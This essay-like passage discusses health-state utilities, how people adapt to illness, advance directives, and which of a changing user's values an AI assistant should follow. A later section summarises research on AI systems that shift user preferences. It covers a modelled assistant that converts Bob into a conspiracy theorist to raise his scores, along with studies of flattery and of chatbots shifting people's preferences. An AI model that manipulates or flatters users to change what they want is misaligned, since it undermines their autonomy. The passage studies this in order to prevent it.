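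The resulting formula gives even the worst state on the questionnaire a utility of about 0.45. It agreed well with a Swedish formula based on people's own health and poorly with every formula based on imagined health states. Its estimates for individual patients were rough, with an average error of 0.18.

Even in this study, patients had to recall their health before the fracture. None of these studies had healthy people value a condition and then value it again once they had it, as the user in the wheelchair did. Researchers running such a study would have to question a very large number of people and wait for some to fall ill. An assistant that stored its users' answers for years would collect this evidence incidentally, though researchers could use it only with the users' consent.

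### Conditions that stay bad

For some conditions, healthy people may be too optimistic. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, expected people to underestimate how bad a condition is when it has no outward sign, as with pain. Pain patients did give pain lower utilities than other people. But Brazier and colleagues describe a comparison of 3,376 patients, who rated their own health, with 2,997 members of the public, who rated imagined states. Pain and mobility problems each lowered the patients' ratings by less than the public's.

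Anxiety and depression lowered the patients' ratings more. They also had the greatest effect of any dimension in large Swedish and Chinese surveys in which people valued their own health. One likely reason is that adapting to a disability depends on being able to find new pleasures and goals, and depression takes away that ability.

Surveys may make severe conditions look better than they are. Brazier and colleagues note that the people who suffer most from a condition may be the least willing or able to answer questions about it, so the patients who do answer may be those who have coped best.

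Uncertainty about the outcome might also slow adaptation. *Happily hopeless* suggests this happens with colostomies that surgeons could reverse. But Peeters and colleagues analysed what seem to be the same patients and found no significant difference between permanent and temporary colostomies in how predictions compared with results.

An assistant therefore can't apply one rule about adaptation to every illness. If a healthy user gives both dialysis and severe depression a utility of 0.5, the evidence suggests that 0.5 may be too low for how life on dialysis would feel and too high for how life with severe depression would feel.

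## Which values to follow when a person changes

The user in the wheelchair answered 0.5 before the accident and 0.8 two years after it, and these answers lead to opposite advice about the operation. Suppose for now that the difference isn't noise and that the user understood the question both times. Each answer is then an accurate measure of what the user valued at the time, and the assistant has to decide which one to base its advice on.

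### Five possible standards

The assistant could follow the earlier answer. People often make plans in a calm moment because they expect to want something else later. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Her plan is useless if the assistant orders fast food as soon as she asks. But the user's 0.5 was a forecast rather than a plan, made by someone who had never needed a wheelchair. Following it would mean recommending a 35% risk of death to a person who likes their life.

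Following the present answer respects the person who has to live with the result and usually knows most about their own situation. It works badly when the person answers at a bad time. Two weeks after the accident, the same user might have said 0.2 and asked for the operation at once. Their answer would have risen to 0.8 if they had waited, but the operation could have killed them before then.

An adviser could use the values the user will hold later, since the user will live with the consequences longest under those values. But judging only by later approval would favor almost any gamble with death. If a life-threatening operation succeeds, the user will probably be glad they had it, and if it fails, they will be dead and unable to regret it.

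Averaging values over time keeps the advice from depending entirely on a single mood. The plain average of 0.5 and 0.8 is 0.65, which equals the utility of the operation, so the advice depends on the weights. If the user held the first view for 30 years and will hold the second for 22, weighting by years gives 0.63, which favours the operation. But weighting by years also counts wishes a person has outgrown, such as a contented 40-year-old accountant's childhood wish to be a footballer.

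The last standard is what the user would conclude with good information and time to think. It could support either answer, but not one that results from a bad forecast or a bad moment. Nobody can observe this conclusion, so the assistant has to guess it and may mistake its own opinion for the user's. Information may not resolve the question either. In Loewenstein and Ubel's experiment, thinking about adaptation didn't significantly change people's answers to the standard gamble or the time trade-off.

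### Whose values health services use

Health services face a similar choice. Unlike NICE, Sweden's Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency prefers the values of people who are in a health state themselves to those of the general public. *Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 82 articles that argue for one side or the other. Each side says the other's preferred group misjudges illness. Healthy people supposedly overlook adaptation, while patients have supposedly forgotten what full health is like or need to see their lives as better than they are.

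Many arguments for using the public's values concern who should decide how to spend tax money. Helgesson and colleagues consider these arguments irrelevant to how good or bad a health state is. The arguments also hardly apply to an assistant with one user. Another argument is that patients might exaggerate their problems to get a treatment funded. But patients often value their own health states more highly than the public does, which makes curing them look less worthwhile.

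Helgesson and colleagues cautiously conclude that patients' values are more accurate, mainly because patients know more about their condition. This favours the wheelchair user's 0.8, but the researchers also found convincing arguments that patients can misrepresent their situation to themselves.

### New skills and lowered expectations

How far to trust the 0.8 may depend on how the user arrived at it. Jølstad (2023), in *Adaptation and illness severity*, lists eight kinds of adaptation that Menzel and colleagues distinguish. The remarks in this table are invented:

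| Kind of adaptation | What the user might say |
|---|---|
| Better skills | "I can get anywhere in town on my own now." |
| Different activities | "I've swapped cycling for wheelchair basketball." |
| Different goals | "I care more about teaching than about sport." |
| A new idea of health | "I don't think of myself as unhealthy." |
| Stoicism | "I've learned to want what I can have." |
| Lowered expectations | "People like me can't expect to work." |
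| Denial | "There's nothing I can't do." |
| Losing sight of full health | "I can't remember what walking was like." |

Menzel and colleagues argue that when health services allocate resources, they should disregard lowered expectations, denial and losing sight of full health. Philosophers have a similar worry about adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wants to what they can get. Jon Elster compared this to the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people in lasting poverty may learn to be satisfied with very little, so their satisfaction is a poor measure of what they are owed. Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum would ask instead what people are able to do and be.

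This argument can be disrespectful when applied to disability, because it lets healthy people dismiss any disabled person who reports a good life. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that a disability can make a life different without making it worse. If so, a wheelchair user who reports a good life may be right. Jølstad also cites Polly Mitchell, who argues that most adaptation to illness doesn't produce adaptive preferences and warns against "denial of testimony". The user's earlier answer of 0.5 isn't neutral either, since it was shaped by a lifetime of walking.

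Jølstad adds that even the doubtful kinds of adaptation reduce suffering. Someone who is poor and content is better off than someone equally poor and miserable. An assistant that ignored a user's contentment because it came from low expectations would miss a real difference in how the user's life feels.

The assistant can avoid judging the user's contentment if it treats goals and factual beliefs differently. "I care more about teaching" describes a goal, which the assistant should accept. "People like me can't expect to work" is partly a factual claim that may be false. The assistant can describe jobs that other wheelchair users do and then repeat the time trade-off. The user's answer could rise as well as fall, because a user who learns that they could work may value life in a wheelchair more.

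### Experiences that people can't value beforehand

The user could at least compare two lives they had known. Paul (2019), a philosopher, discusses choices in which this is impossible. In one example, Dracula invites someone to become a vampire, but they can't know what being a vampire is like without becoming one. *Transformative Experience*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives parenthood as the standard real case. Having a child can change what people care about most, and they can't learn from other parents what it will be like for them.

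Suppose a user is deciding whether to have a child, and that we somehow knew all four of these utilities:

| | By the user's present values | By the values they would have as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Life without a child | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Life with a child | 0.60 | 0.90 |

A user will be glad of their choice whether they stay childless and keep their present values or become a parent, so their later approval supports whichever option they pick.

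The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes deciding by a weighted average of the utilities of a person's past, present and future selves. With equal weights on the two columns, life with a child scores 0.75 and life without one 0.65. If the present values get more than two-thirds of the weight, life without a child scores higher. No survey can supply that weight. The average also requires both columns to use the same scale, but a parent may picture a different best life from the one they pictured before having a child.

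Paul suggests asking whether a person wants to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. An assistant can ask the user this. It can also report how other people rated their lives after the same change, provided it presents this as a rough forecast about a group. It shouldn't store 0.90 as this user's utility for a life they have never lived.

### Advance directives

Some people leave instructions for their care in case they can no longer make decisions about it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with dementia who seems carefree and always cheerful. Suppose that Margo, while still well, had refused future life-prolonging treatment, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics could cure. According to *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives*, Dworkin argued that it would be crueller to ignore her refusal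 than to follow it, because ignoring it would violate her autonomy and dignity.

The argument depends on two kinds of interest, which *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives* explains with the example of golf. A casual player has an experiential interest in a game because they enjoy it, and someone who doesn't enjoy golf misses nothing important. Critical interests concern what makes a life go well, and people are worse off when these are unmet, even if they don't notice. Dworkin generally ranked critical interests higher, so Margo's present enjoyment couldn't override her earlier view of how her life should end.

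Rebecca Dresser, in *Advance Care Planning*, gives reasons to limit such directives. People may lack the information to make them well, they predict life with dementia poorly, and following a directive can harm the person who now has dementia. Dresser also raises the possibility of discrimination against the later self. The studies of dialysis and colostomy patients give some support to the point about prediction, but those patients could still report how they felt and compare their life with an earlier one, which Margo may not be able to do.

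In *Alzheimer's, Advance Directives, and Interpretive Authority*, Barzun (2023) would generally enforce directives but let a patient's representative make a fresh judgment where the wording is vague. An assistant could reduce the vagueness by asking a healthy user, "If you later had dementia and seemed happy, should these instructions still apply?" A clear answer wouldn't satisfy Dresser, but the family would know that the user had thought of this case. If the user then loses the ability to decide, the assistant should show the family and doctors the dated answer and leave the decision to them.

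### When the assistant changes its user

In all of these cases, something other than the adviser changed the person. Carroll and colleagues study an AI system whose own actions can change what its user wants. In their model, the system acts in a series of steps. Each action can alter both the world and the person's "cognitive state", which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The person's state determines how they score an action, so the total depends on whose scores the designers add up:

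total = R(θ₁, a₁) + R(θ₂, a₂) + …

Here a₁ is the first action, θ₁ is the version of the person who scores it, and R is the score.

In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first time, Bob scores this at −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he gives each showing +100. If leaving Bob alone scores 0, ten showings earn

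−100 + 9 × 100 = 800

A system that maximizes Bob's score at each moment will therefore convert him, although he would have objected at the start.

Using only the person's original values doesn't solve the problem. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. A system that follows this ambition pushes him into writing poetry. He comes to hate it, but the system keeps pushing because it still scores outcomes by his original values.

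Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a fault in each:

| Whose scores count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person as they are at each step | The system gains by making Bob easier to please |
| The person as they are at the end | Manipulation can pay off in a single step |
| The person as they were at the start | Early views become fixed, or the system pushes Derek into a life he hates |
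| The person as they would have become without the system | The system can't help them develop further, and may still push Derek |
| The person at each step, if their values develop as they would have without the system | The system may do almost nothing |
| The present person, looking one step ahead | The system offers clickbait, which appeals now and disappoints later |
| One version that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it, and the system may still push the person away from it |
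| Every version, each of which must do at least as well as if the system did nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option that passes |

Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem. Planning further ahead lets the system account for the harm clickbait does, but it also gives the system more time to make up for the score lost in converting Bob. Carroll and colleagues consider a simple class of cases in which the person can change once and can't change back. They prove that a system that adds up the person's scores at each moment will always bring about the change if it plans far enough ahead and the average score after the change is higher than it could achieve without the change.

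They also point out that the same numbers can fit a story in which the influence looks good. For example, Bob might hate piano lessons at first and love them later. So we can't tell from the scores alone whether the system helped or manipulated him.

The strictest objective, in the last row, gives usable advice in some cases. An operation with a 10% risk of death has a utility of 0.90, which is higher than both of the wheelchair user's answers, so it passes. The operation with a 35% risk fails because it is worse by the user's present values. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that following this standard would often mean doing nothing, and that influence is unavoidable and can be good. They would let a system pursue the person's well-being, provided that it doesn't create too much conflict between the person's short-term wants and deeper commitments, and that the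 person still endorses the result at the end.

Requiring Bob's endorsement at the end wouldn't protect him, because by then he likes conspiracy theories. His protection therefore depends largely on the further limits that Kanwal and Tran want on manipulation and false beliefs. Their proposal is a mathematical sketch, and the hard part is measuring these things in a real user.

Doing nothing can also affect a person's values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that holding people to their current values could keep them from the experiences through which values often change. It also suggests that an assistant closely fitted to its user earns more trust and so gains more influence. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people told the chatbot more about themselves as they grew closer to it, though they grew closer even without personalization.

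### Evidence that AI use shifts preferences

The best evidence so far comes from Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. Working with OpenAI, they randomly assigned 981 people to talk to ChatGPT about personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Before and after the study, participants said whether they would choose an AI, and whether they would choose a human, to discuss personal issues.

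| Topic | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Because the study assigned topics at random, the difference between groups is good evidence that personal conversations changed people's stated preferences. The study doesn't show whom participants later turned to. It also can't identify whose answers changed because of the conversations, since some would have changed anyway.

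Shi and colleagues also ran two short experiments in which people spent five minutes discussing an emotional experience with either an AI or a stranger. By the paper's counts, 68% of the AI group and 62% of the stranger group preferred an AI beforehand. Afterwards, 70% of the AI group and 46% of the stranger group would choose an AI next time. Most of the final gap therefore came from people in the stranger group who shifted towards human listeners.

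People who talked to the AI also found it more supportive than they had expected, so some of the change may be ordinary learning, but flattery could produce the same result. In the month-long study, people whose AI more often validated their feelings were more likely to choose an AI at the end, although this is only a correlation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports the harm described in its title and includes a three-week study with 12 sessions.

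In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of lost autonomy in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Severe cases of users handing their moral judgments to the AI occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The researchers detected no case in which this had clearly distorted a user's values, but a single conversation would rarely reveal one. They did find users who regretted sending messages the AI had written and said things such as "it wasn't me". In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave higher than average approval to those with more potential to undermine their autonomy, so an assistant can't use approval to check that its influence is harmless.

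General preferences may be more stable. Nearly all the participants studied by Kirk and colleagues stood by their earlier descriptions of how an AI should behave, even though the share who used AI daily rose from 5% to 32% between 2023 and 2025. They saw their old descriptions before answering, which may have encouraged them to agree.

### What to do with a changed answer

When an answer changes, the assistant should first repeat the question, which the retest studies support well. With the error from the Beirut study, one answer of 0.5 before the accident and one of 0.8 after it are too close to rule out chance. An average of 0.8 over about eight answers after the accident would be just enough to rule it out. Further repetition adds little, because the assistant has only one answer from before the accident and can't go back for more. With four answers from each period, a difference of 0.20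 would be enough, which is a reason to ask about important outcomes more than once before anything changes.

Next, the assistant should ask why the person changed. Keswani and colleagues argue that it should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness or inattention. Asking also reveals misread questions, as it did in the think-aloud study. But people can invent reasons afterwards, and written explanations didn't improve predictions in the heart transplant survey. No study described here tests whether a stated reason distinguishes a lasting change from a passing one.

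The assistant should then check what the user has experienced or learned since the first answer. Two years in a wheelchair is relevant, and so is a new fact about the operation. The research on adaptation supports giving lived experience extra weight, but it doesn't establish how much, and a user's experience only two weeks after an accident may be misleading.

Checking whether the assistant itself caused the change is harder. The assistant can search its records for times when it praised one answer, argued for it or kept returning to the subject. It can also ask the user again, in neutral words, after a break from such conversations. The experiments show that AI can shift the preferences of a group, but there is no tested way to tell whether it has shifted one user's. An assistant is also a poor judge of its own influence, so the user or an independent reviewer should be able to see the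 records.

The assistant must judge whether to update or hold. If the wheelchair user's answer stays near 0.8, they attribute it to their work and friends, and the records show no pressure, the assistant should update and advise against the operation. If the assistant had spent two years telling them how wonderfully they were coping, it should tell them this, keep both answers and hold off on a firm recommendation. It can support choices that are good under both answers, such as an operation with a 10% risk of death. Waiting is usually safer than an irreversible step, unless the operation will soon be unavailable.

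Small, reversible preferences don't need all this. If the user of the shopping assistant wants fewer questions, the assistant can change the setting the same day and show how to change it back. The assistant also shouldn't use an old answer to overrule a user who is able to decide. When Alice made her rule about unhealthy food, her assistant should have asked how she would be able to cancel it. She might have chosen a one-day wait. Then, when she asked for fast food, the assistant would remind her of the rule and place the order if she still wanted to drop the rule the next day.
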